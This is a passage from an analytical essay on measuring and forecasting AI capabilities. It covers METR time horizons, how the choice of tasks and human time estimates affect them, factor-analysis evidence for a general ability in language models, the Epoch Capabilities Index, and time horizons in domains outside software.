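| All 10 | 50% | 65% | 15 points |

Each row's contribution is the change in success rate multiplied by the row's share of the tasks. Two thirds of the gain comes from reliability and one third from a new task. If these are all 4-hour tasks and the curve keeps a slope of 0.42, the horizon grows from 4 hours to about 11. Yet model B solves only one of the four tasks that model A never solved, and it solves that one only half the time.

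Greater reliability alone can lengthen a horizon considerably. If GPT-5 had always solved the third of tasks on which its results were mixed, its success rate near its horizon would have risen from about 50% to 67%. A matching improvement at other task lengths would roughly triple the horizon, again using a slope of 0.42. METR's horizon estimates grew by slightly more than that from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6. But once a model reliably solves its mixed tasks, its horizon can grow further only if it solves tasks it had always failed. GPT-3 solved none of the HCAST problems, so all later models' success on them began from a success rate of zero.

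The split between new tasks and reliability depends on how far apart the two models are. Suppose a model C always solves all ten tasks. In a direct comparison with model A, 80% of its gain comes from new tasks. If the steps from A to B and from B to C are measured separately and added up, the figure is 70%. The difference comes from the task that B solved half the time. Its gain counts entirely as new in the direct comparison, but half of it counts as reliability when B is included. The share counted as reliability will therefore tend to be higher between successive models than between models several years apart.

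A new task may also come from a family that the older model had partly solved. To forecast success on never-mastered families, the analyst has to split the new-task share again, by whether the older model had any success in the task's family.

Bad luck inflates the new-task share, because an older model that could sometimes do a task may have failed every recorded run, and any later success on that task then counts as new. A task the older model had no chance of doing can't be mistaken for one it could do, since it would never record a success. More runs of the older model on the tasks it failed would reduce the bias.

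METR's March note contains enough data for a small split of this kind. Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate below 100% on six of the suite's 34 public tasks, and the note gives the success rates of both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on those six.

| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local research, "which does worse" | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 | 0% | 83% | 83 points |
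| Reinforcement learning for a small chat model | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| Language-model inference for Rust coding contests | 25% | 100% | 75 points |
| Small-scale study of scaling laws | 25% | 86% | 61 points |
| Repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% | 50 points |

The gains total 369 points. About half of that (183 points) comes from the two tasks that Opus 4.5 never solved, and the rest comes from improved reliability. The chat-model problem appears to be the only task in its family, so Opus 4.6's success on it counts as broader competence than Opus 4.5 had. The symbolic regression task is one level of a larger family, so success on it counts as broader competence only if Opus 4.5 also failed the other levels.

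Six tasks are too few to generalise from, and the half attributed to new tasks is probably an overestimate. Opus 4.5's success rates on the last four problems, the research-engineering ones, are all multiples of 25%, so it may have had as few as four runs on each. A model with a 25% chance of success would fail all four runs nearly a third of the time.

### How the choice of tasks changes the result

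A patchy model's score depends heavily on which tasks METR includes. The January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, gives an idea of how much. METR increased the number of tasks rated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows six of those models.

| Model | Horizon on the old suite | Horizon on the revised suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
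| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Growth now looks faster because the older models' time horizons fell and the newer models' rose. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024. It stayed at 196 days for the trend since 2019, but METR reused its old figures for the earliest models.

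METR also changed the software that runs the tests, which could have affected the results. To check, it ran three models on the new suite with both the old and new software and got nearly the same horizons. It attributes most of the changes in horizons to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

These differences arose within one suite, even though the same organisation selected the tasks by similar standards. If replacing about a third of the suite can change one model's horizon by half, a horizon is a weak guide to success on task families of a different kind.

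Adding tasks made the estimates more precise for a while. The upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But Cotra reports that when METR measured Opus 4.6 a few weeks later, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the suite. The title of the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues describes research-relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

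### Whether developers can train for the suite

Horizons could also lengthen because developers train their models on the subjects that the suite covers. This is shash42's main charge in the December 2025 blog post that also questioned Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. During 2025 the best models' horizons moved through the range from one to four hours, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. The published description of HCAST lists each task's subject, and many tasks in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A developer could buy or generate practice tasks on the same subjects, and success on one or two more tasks would lengthen the horizon noticeably. shash42 points out that developers have commercial reasons to train on these subjects anyway, and does not accuse them of aiming at METR's chart.

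The post also shows that a model's horizon contains little information about which tasks it solved. Its author fixed the curve's slope, calculated horizons from each model's overall score alone, and still found an exponential trend. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that the trend does not depend on the curve's shape. The employee said it appears because the tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of length and models' raw scores rise at a steady rate. This supports the trend on METR's tasks, but a raw score can rise steadily through gains in a few subjects.

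METR's March note compares each model's horizon on the full suite with its horizon on the private tasks, whose instructions and solutions METR has not published. For most models, the two 50% horizons differed by only 5–10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was 40% lower on the private tasks, almost entirely because of the research-engineering problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the model is good at optimisation problems in general and a few tasks can have a large effect on the estimate.

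This comparison checks for leaked tasks, but it can't rule out training on the same subjects, because HCAST's description covers the private tasks too. If Opus 4.6 improved mainly on optimisation problems, its horizon grew partly because of gains on one kind of task, whether or not Anthropic meant to improve it on METR's suite.

In METR's January note on the limits of the measure, Thomas Kwa concedes part of this criticism. He writes that any task a program can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers train their models extensively this way. To build gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance at all, METR would need more realistic environments than the AI companies have. Kwa also says that the data are too sparse for some analyses of subsets. He still stands by the long-run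 trend, in which the time horizon on software and research tasks doubles every six to seven months, because it does not depend on the exact horizon of any one model.

### How well human time tracks difficulty

If the estimates of how long tasks take humans are wrong, a task family can look unusually hard or easy for its length when it isn't. Some of these estimates are unreliable. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

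METR's March note estimates the effect of such errors by adding random noise to the human times, recording how the horizon changes, and extrapolating back to times with no noise. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon would then fall from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes. This estimate is very uncertain, because the same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. A cruder correction, capping every task at eight hours, shortened recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

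In November 2026, ErnestScribbler estimated how uncertainty in the human completion times affects the trend in time horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the confidence intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%. If all the human times were too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. This would not change the doubling time, because the shift would be the same for every model.

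An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the doubling time could change, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it did. In his January note, Kwa reports a similar worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham that a consistent error in the estimated times of the longest tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

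Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimated each task's difficulty from AI models' successes and failures alone, using two-parameter item response theory, and then compared it with human time. On METR's original 170 tasks, the logarithm of human time rose linearly with difficulty, with an R² of 0.81. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.3 times as much human time. Using this conversion, they found that the best models' horizons doubled about every six months, close to METR's result.

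Part of that close fit comes from the wide range of task lengths, from seconds to more than a day. Almost any sensible measure of difficulty would rate training a model as harder than choosing a file. In METR's comparison of human time with average success, R² was 0.83. It fell to about 0.5 when a reader of shash42's post repeated the comparison without the single-step tasks. A strong overall relation is therefore compatible with the flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

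Liu and colleagues also reduce each model's runs on a METR task to one result, counting the task as solved if at least half the runs succeeded. This removes the difference between even and patchy models. In the ten-task example, model A would get credit for six tasks and model B for seven, so the gain in reliability would not show up and all the progress would appear to come from a new task.

They then applied the conversion to other collections, including Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest problems with recorded human solving times. More than 92% of their predicted times were between half and twice the recorded ones, although R² was only 0.45. But they first removed every Cybench problem that no model had solved, because they couldn't reliably estimate a problem's difficulty from failures alone. The test therefore provides no evidence about the problems that would matter most for forecasting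 success on never-mastered families.

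## Factor analysis and the case for a general ability

Most of METR's tasks involve software, so longer horizons are evidence about other work only if success in different areas rises together. One reason to expect this would be that a general ability contributes to success on every kind of task. Longer horizons would then suggest progress on task families that AI has never mastered, even before any model solved one. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether people have such an ability. Their main tool is factor analysis, which uses a few unobserved quantities to explain the correlations among scores on many tests. Researchers now apply it to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and tasks used to compare AI models.

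### From correlations to a factor

Factor analysis starts with a table of scores, with a row for each test taker and a column for each test. The analyst calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. A correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no straight-line relation. These correlations form the correlation matrix.

The simplest explanation of the matrix is a single factor, g. The score x on test j is then

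xⱼ = λⱼ · g + eⱼ

where scores and g all have an average of zero and a variance of one. The loading, λ, measures how strongly the test depends on the factor, and e covers everything peculiar to that test, including luck. If the e terms are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Four tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would have correlations ranging from 0.72 for the first pair to 0.42 for the last. The analyst works backwards, looking for loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations.

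The square of a loading is the share of that test's variance that the factor explains. In the example, the factor explains 81% of the variance on the first test, 36% on the last, and about 58% on average. If arithmetic tests correlate with one another more than their loadings on g imply, the analyst adds a second factor for arithmetic. Analysts commonly decide when to stop adding factors by using parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that explain more variance than those from random tables of the same size.

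Many AI studies use a related method, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. PCA doesn't separate out the variance specific to each test, so it gives higher percentages than factor analysis. If every pair among five tests has a correlation of 0.71, a single factor explains 71% of the variance and the first principal component explains 77%. If the five tests were uncorrelated, the first component would still explain 20%.

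### Why human test scores rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on diverse mental tests all correlate positively. Later researchers found the same pattern in many populations. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, report that human tests correlate at 0.45 to 0.50 on average and that the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that general factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. Psychologists largely accept this pattern but disagree about its cause.

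Spearman proposed a common cause, a "mental energy" that every test draws on. Others have suggested processing speed or a particular brain network. If any of these explanations is right, people with a high g should also be stronger in any untested ability that draws on the same source. How much stronger would still depend on the ability's loading on g, which nobody can calculate without test scores.

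Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent elements and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about 250 of their 500 elements, and their scores correlate at about 0.5, close to the average found in people. With ten such tests, only about one element is used in all of them. On this account, an untested ability correlates with the tests only as far as it uses the same elements, so a high g is no evidence of an ability that uses different ones. And if a task needs all its elements, lacking even one is enough to fail it.

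In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutual reinforcement. Abilities may begin unrelated and then help one another grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges vocabulary. An untested ability would benefit if it were connected to the others and the person used it, but without such connections it could stay weak while the rest improved.

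All three explanations can produce the same correlation matrix, so factor analysis alone can't distinguish between them. Krakauer separates "psychometric g", the statistical pattern, from "psychological g", a single capacity that causes it. A forecast about task families that AI has never mastered requires something closer to psychological g, and those families must also depend on that capacity.

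### One factor or several in language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find such factors in AI. They analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together these explained 82% of the variance, but the sample was small and the fit was poor by the usual standards.

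Ilić and Gignac used far more models. They took 3,862 entries from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, which left 591 models with scores on 12 tests. They expected to find a general factor above four abilities familiar from human research, but that structure did not fit the scores. They settled on a general factor and a weaker factor shared by the knowledge and reading tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, well above the human figure. This may be partly because some tests had thousands of questions, so luck had little effect on their scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average was 0.63. The lack of spatial tests, which human test batteries often include, may also have made the general factor look stronger.

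The one-factor and three-factor results conflict less than they seem to. The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, so there could still be a general factor above them.

Later studies also found one large factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed scores on ten widely used benchmarks, all of which had loadings above 0.76 on that factor. Krakauer applied PCA to the scores of models with complete results on five benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used Hugging Face leaderboard results on 19 kinds of puzzle from the BIG-Bench Hard collection.

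| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance for the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance that the factors explain together |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Krakauer's is the highest partly because PCA gives higher figures, especially with few tests. The percentages also depend on which tests are used. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results to unmet preconditions for factor analysis, such as having tests that cover most of the relevant abilities.

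The assumed relation between ability and score also affects the result. Kearns's 72% comes from an analysis that assumes scores rise in a straight line with ability, but real scores flatten out near 100% and near the level of random guessing. When Kearns used an S-shaped curve instead, the largest factor's share fell to 41%, and two other factors had shares of 37% and 14%. Kearns had expected the dominant factor to reflect model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Adding size to the analysis did make the split more even, but the curve alone had already produced nearly the same split.

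Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible factor structures using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. They preferred the structure in which each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to the benchmark. Larger models scored much higher on the general factor. After accounting for the general factor, size made little difference to most of the benchmark-specific factors, although it still mattered for MMLU-Pro, which requires a lot of knowledge.

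### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from about 40 benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It is the two-parameter model from item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

log(s / (1 − s)) = α(C − D)

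Here s is the model's expected score, C its capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. The fit estimates C, D and α from scores alone, without using release dates, computing power or human time. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. The formula handles the missing scores by comparing models through the benchmarks they share. If models A and B were both tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, it can place A and C on the same scale. Like a time horizon, the index can therefore compare models released years apart.

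Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that has the same estimated difficulty. A model needs about 13 more points on the index to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 more to do so on WeirdML.

The index assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is untrue but defend it as a useful simplification. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tested the assumption with PCA. The first component explained about half the variance, and the benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive weights. The second component, which was only borderline significant, had positive weights for tasks in which a model acts on its own, such as operating a computer, and negative weights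 for vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

### Benchmarks that every model fails

If every model gets the lowest possible score on a benchmark, the scores have no variance and their correlations with scores on other benchmarks are undefined. The analyst has to drop the benchmark, so a general factor always comes from tests on which at least some models succeed.

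The first success on a benchmark brings it back into the analysis but provides little information, because whether the benchmark appears to depend on the general factor is determined by which model succeeded. Suppose 20 models have general abilities evenly spaced from 1 to 20, and only one of them solves anything on a new benchmark. If it is the strongest model, as we would expect if there were a general ability, the benchmark's correlation with general ability is 0.38. If it is the tenth strongest, the correlation is about zero.

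The index has a similar weakness. Before fitting, Epoch AI changes any score of zero to 0.1%, because its formula can't use exact zeros. If every model scored zero, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would depend mostly on this substitute value and on the fit's starting assumptions. Ho and colleagues also think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models' scores on them lie on the flat, lower end of the curve.

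### Bigger and newer models

Benchmark scores also correlate because researchers compare models of very different sizes and ages. A small model from 2022 does worse than a large one from 2025 on almost everything, so even scores for unrelated skills correlate in such a sample.

Release date explains part of the general factor, but far from all of it. Krakauer found that a linear trend over time accounted for between 47% of the variance (on a set of school mathematics problems) and 72% (on graduate-level science questions). Two benchmarks with these percentages would have a correlation of 0.58 even if they shared only the date trend. After Krakauer removed the trend from each of the five benchmarks, their average correlation was still 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

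Model size could explain much of the rest, since developers often release small and large versions of a model together. In Kearns's data, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after removing the effect of size. Neither analysis removed the effects of size and date together or accounted for other shared influences, such as the quality of the training data.

Many of the models are also closely related, because people make new leaderboard entries by merging existing models or training them a little further. Thousands of entries may therefore contain far fewer independent observations. Hardy and colleagues estimated each model's general factor, adjusting for its size, type and submitter. Their ranking broadly agreed with the leaderboard, but only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% of theirs. The single score is thus least dependable for the best models, which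 seem most likely to achieve the first successes on never-mastered families.

A narrower range of models might show more specialisation. Krakauer, whose title refers to such a change, found that the first component on four benchmarks explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released after September 2024. Four models are far too few to establish a decline. With four models, at most three components can have any variance, so the first would explain at least a third of it even if the scores were unrelated. When Krakauer added models one by one to a growing sample, the first component's share never fell below 90%.

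A forecaster who expects larger and newer models next year can reasonably expect higher scores on many benchmarks, whatever the cause. But these correlations come from benchmarks where scores have so far risen with model size and time, and a task family that has stayed at zero through several generations of larger models has shown no visible improvement.

### Differences between models and the skills behind them

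A factor describes how models differ from one another, not how any one of them works. Nearly every test in these studies requires a model to read English. If all the models read it equally well, reading English would not appear as a factor, even though every model would fail those tests without it. A skill that all the models lack would not appear either.

To look for such gaps, Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests and gave them to ten models. One was Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test taker completes a 3×3 grid of patterns that follows hidden rules. Psychologists regard it as a standard measure of people's ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The models' combined score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on ordinary benchmarks, but their score on the picture version of the matrices alone correlated at only 0.09. With no more than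 ten models, the true correlation for the picture version could easily be as high as 0.6. Still, in a small sample, a test can be nearly unrelated to the benchmark average even though the ten standard benchmarks share one strong factor.

The picture format seems to have been an obstacle. In another of the three tests, the model had to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes it had already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw only pictures of the boxes and 0.99 when it also got the same information as text. The general factor derived from mostly text-based benchmarks would not reveal this weakness.

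Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should stop looking for an underlying intelligence. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a wide range of tasks:

E(M) = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(M, t) is model M's score on task t, and Q is the population of tasks that the evaluator cares about. This definition doesn't require a hidden trait or a permanent list of tasks that stand for intelligence. The paper also proposes measuring how success changes with difficulty, because two models can have the same average but fail on different tasks, for instance one only on easy tasks and the other only on hard ones.

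This approach avoids inferring a mental capacity from a statistical factor, but it can't predict success on a task family that has no results. If a never-mastered family makes up 1% of Q, failing all of it lowers a model's average by at most one percentage point. Sorting tasks by difficulty doesn't help either, since nobody knows the difficulty of a task that every model fails.

### Developers train for many benchmarks at once

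AI developers can create correlations between unrelated skills by improving a model on many of them at once, because customers want them all. Human testing has no close parallel to this. Epoch AI's article on "Claudiness" describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and developers do a lot of work on many abilities.

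Suppose models need ten unrelated skills and each developer splits its budget equally among them. A developer with twice the budget then makes a model that is better at all ten, so a factor analysis finds one strong factor. An eleventh skill that nobody pays to develop stays at zero however high a model scores on that factor, because the factor measures the developers' budgets.

Epoch AI sees the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and other tasks that models carry out on their own, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their one-number formula. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Google's Gemini models beat their predicted scores there.

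Hardy and colleagues offer further evidence that targeted training can have narrow effects. Models set up to follow instructions in a chat format scored much higher on the factor specific to IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether models follow instructions such as formatting requirements. They scored somewhat lower on the general factor and on the factor for MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, although the MuSR effect was less consistent. Model size had almost no effect on the IFEval factor. These are associations among public models, not experimental results, so other differences between the models could explain them.

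Neither world has to describe AI completely, because skills may share a common base and still need separate training to become reliable. To test how far the general factor reaches, Epoch AI suggests using an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what was in the training data, and because people pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly.

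### Predicting benchmarks left out of the analysis

The main reply to these objections is that a general score predicts results on tests that weren't used to calculate it. If it keeps predicting results on new benchmarks, a forecaster may not need to know why.

Ho and colleagues tested their capability score against METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and used the rest to check it. The score accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). When they did the same with each of the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data, the median R² was 0.62, so combining many benchmarks evidently removes a lot of noise. But the models came from several years of rapid progress, and a wide range of release dates raises the correlation between any measures that improve over time. Epoch AI notes in its own comparison of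 benchmarks that models released far apart in time rank similarly on almost any of them. The median correlation in that comparison was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and still 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

In a harder test, Kearns left out one of the 19 kinds of puzzle at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing kind to learn how they depended on those abilities, and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error, on a scale that stretches out scores near the extremes, was 1.16 with his own method, 1.47 with PCA and 3.56 with model size alone, so scores on other puzzles contain useful information beyond size. His method and PCA both used five dimensions rather than one, although the first dimension dominated in the PCA version.

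The predictions were much worse for some puzzles than for others. On "Web of lies", where the model has to work out who is telling the truth, the squared error of Kearns's method was 4.8, four times its average. Model size also explained only 12% of the variance on this puzzle, less than on any other. A general score is a poor guide to tests that depend on it only weakly, and a forecaster can't rule out in advance that a task family AI has never mastered is one of them.

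In a single-factor model, how well g predicts a test's scores depends on the test's loading. With a loading of 0.87, g explains about 75% of the variance in scores, and knowing g halves the typical prediction error. With a loading of 0.3, g explains 9% of the variance, and knowing it reduces the typical error by only about 5%. Calculating the loading requires scores that vary between models.

Hardy and colleagues compared factor structures partly by how often each gave a correct answer a higher predicted chance of being correct than a wrong one. A structure with a single general factor did so in 90% of comparisons. A structure with six separate benchmark factors and no general factor did so in 95%, the same as the structure they preferred, although the six-factor structure explained the correlations between benchmarks less well. A model's record on a benchmark thus predicts its other answers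 there better than its general ability does. For a never-mastered family, that record contains only failures, so the forecaster must rely on general ability, the weaker predictor.

Kearns also describes how Ruan and colleagues (2024) used components from seven benchmarks to predict results on harder tasks, including some with seemingly sudden gains. They too fitted the relation using weaker models' scores on those tasks. This is a reasonable way to forecast results on a benchmark where progress has begun. But when all the weaker models score zero, their scores show no trend to extrapolate.

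The Epoch index shows how much a forecast depends on that slope. Suppose GPT-5, which has an index of 150, scores 1% on a new benchmark. To score 50%, a model would need an index of about 172 if the benchmark has the same slope as ARC-AGI, or about 207 if it has the same slope as WeirdML. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the pace of progress converts to roughly 15 points a year, so a model would reach 50% about a year and a half after GPT-5 with ARC-AGI's slope and nearly four years after it with WeirdML's. If GPT-5 scores zero instead, the wait could be longer with either slope, and the index provides no upper limit.

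## Time horizons in other domains

The most direct way to test whether the software trend extends to other work is to measure time horizons in that work. Such measurements can support two claims. The first is that horizons grow at similar rates across domains, even if the horizon is an hour in one domain and a minute in another. The second is that a model's horizon in software indicates how well the same model will do in another domain, such as law. A forecaster relying on the first claim still needs a measured starting horizon in law, whereas the second would let them estimate it from the software horizon.

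### Estimating horizons from published scores

In July 2025 METR compared nine benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some information on how long the tasks take people. The subjects included programming, mathematics contests, science questions, computer use, video and self-driving. Where a benchmark reported results for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups, METR fitted both the horizon and the slope of the curve.

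Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both a model's time horizon and the slope of the curve relating its success to task length. For these benchmarks, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time, roughly the average on its own task suite at the time. It then found the horizon that made the curve's average predicted success rate match the published score. On multiple-choice tests, it also accounted for lucky guesses.

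The assumed slope strongly affects the estimated horizon when a score is far from 50%. Suppose every task on a benchmark takes people 10 minutes and a model scores 90%. Its horizon is 27 hours with a slope of 0.3, about two hours with a slope of 0.6, and 36 minutes with a slope of 1.2. If the model scores 50%, its horizon is 10 minutes whatever the slope. When METR tried the shortcut on its own suite, most horizons were within 25% of the fuller estimates. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with a much steeper slope, the shortcut made the best models' horizons too long.

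Some of the human times were rough too. METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems from a mathematics benchmark and solved 24. For LiveCodeBench, he used the times that similar problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews.

### Similar growth from different levels

In programming, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were far shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months. Over two years, a horizon grows 256-fold if it doubles every three months, but 2.3-fold if it doubles every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but the rates differed greatly. Tesla's figure is also a doubtful measure of the best self-driving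 systems, because METR thought that Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data, was probably far ahead.

If time horizons in two domains grow at the same rate, the domain with the shorter horizon trails the other by a fixed amount of time. In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons for computer use were about 50 times shorter than in the other domains. That gap is 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years at four months per doubling, which agrees with METR's description of computer use as about two years behind. At Tesla's rate, closing the same gap would take more than nine years. METR had few domains with short horizons and said it did not know whether such domains would catch up or stagnate.

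Computer use has improved since then. Epoch AI describes OSWorld, one of the benchmarks METR used, as a set of simple tasks that take people a median of 112 seconds. At the time of Epoch's comparison, the best systems scored a little over 40%, against 73% for people. OSWorld's creators had found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three quarters of a sample of 550 failures, so better clicking alone could raise scores on many of the tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it claimed the model was much better than its predecessors at controlling computers (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). OpenAI's videos showed it formatting legal documents and navigating the website of the Texas motor-vehicle department. These demonstrations, which OpenAI chose, suggest that computer use is catching up, but they don't provide a time horizon.

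### Questions about long videos

On tests of video understanding, METR used the length of each video as the time a human would need, and found that this length barely predicted success. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 17 hours.

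One possible reason is that most of a long video is irrelevant to the question. To check this, METR ran a small OpenAI model on the 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks the video segments needed for each answer. Success fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, but the data were also consistent with no drop.

METR suspects that questions about longer videos don't require more steps. A question about an hour-long film may depend on two or three moments, just like a question about a short clip. A person can skip to those moments, so video length is not a good measure of how long a person needs to answer. METR had no timings of people answering the questions, so it could not tell whether actual answering times would have predicted AI success better than video length.

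### Workers' ratings of job tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that covers text-based work across most of the US economy. It started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 selected the tasks on which AI could save at least 10% of the time, and GPT-5 wrote short, self-contained examples of them. Each example went to five of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, with answers limited to 700 words. People with experience in the occupation then estimated how long the task would take and rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

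The paper first appeared in April 2026, and its July revision has 60,845 ratings on 6,648 tasks. 60% of the ratings were 7 or more. Human time predicted success only weakly, with the success rate falling about 7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in human time. In log-odds, the fall was 0.27, compared with 1.08 when Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's original data. If a model succeeds on 60% of 90-minute tasks, its predicted success rate on 15-hour tasks is 53% with the shallower slope and 34% with the steeper one.

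Mertens and colleagues tested three explanations for why their curve is flatter than METR's. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data hardly changed its slope. Errors in the workers' time estimates would have to be implausibly large to explain the gap, typically a factor of 5.5. Pooling many models and kinds of work could also have flattened the curve, but separate curves for each model and each job family were still much flatter than METR's. Mertens and colleagues think the likelier reason is that METR's tasks have more definite right answers and a narrower mix of skills. Subject matter alone doesn't explain the gap, because the slope in their own computing and mathematics category was also shallow, at 0.29. The form of the test may matter more, since METR runs the model's code, whereas these raters read a short answer and can miss errors that running a program would expose. A 700-word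 answer to a task that takes a person 25 hours may also leave out much of the work.

Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70%. Mertens and colleagues also calculated that the length of task a model could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This looks faster than METR's software trend only because success hardly depends on task length, so a small improvement greatly increases the length at which models succeed half the time. The comparison below uses METR's January 2026 doubling time and the slope of 0.42 from earlier examples.

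| | METR's software tasks | Job tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds per doubling of human time | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Doubling time | 4.3 months | 2.7 months |
| Growth in the odds of success per year | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |

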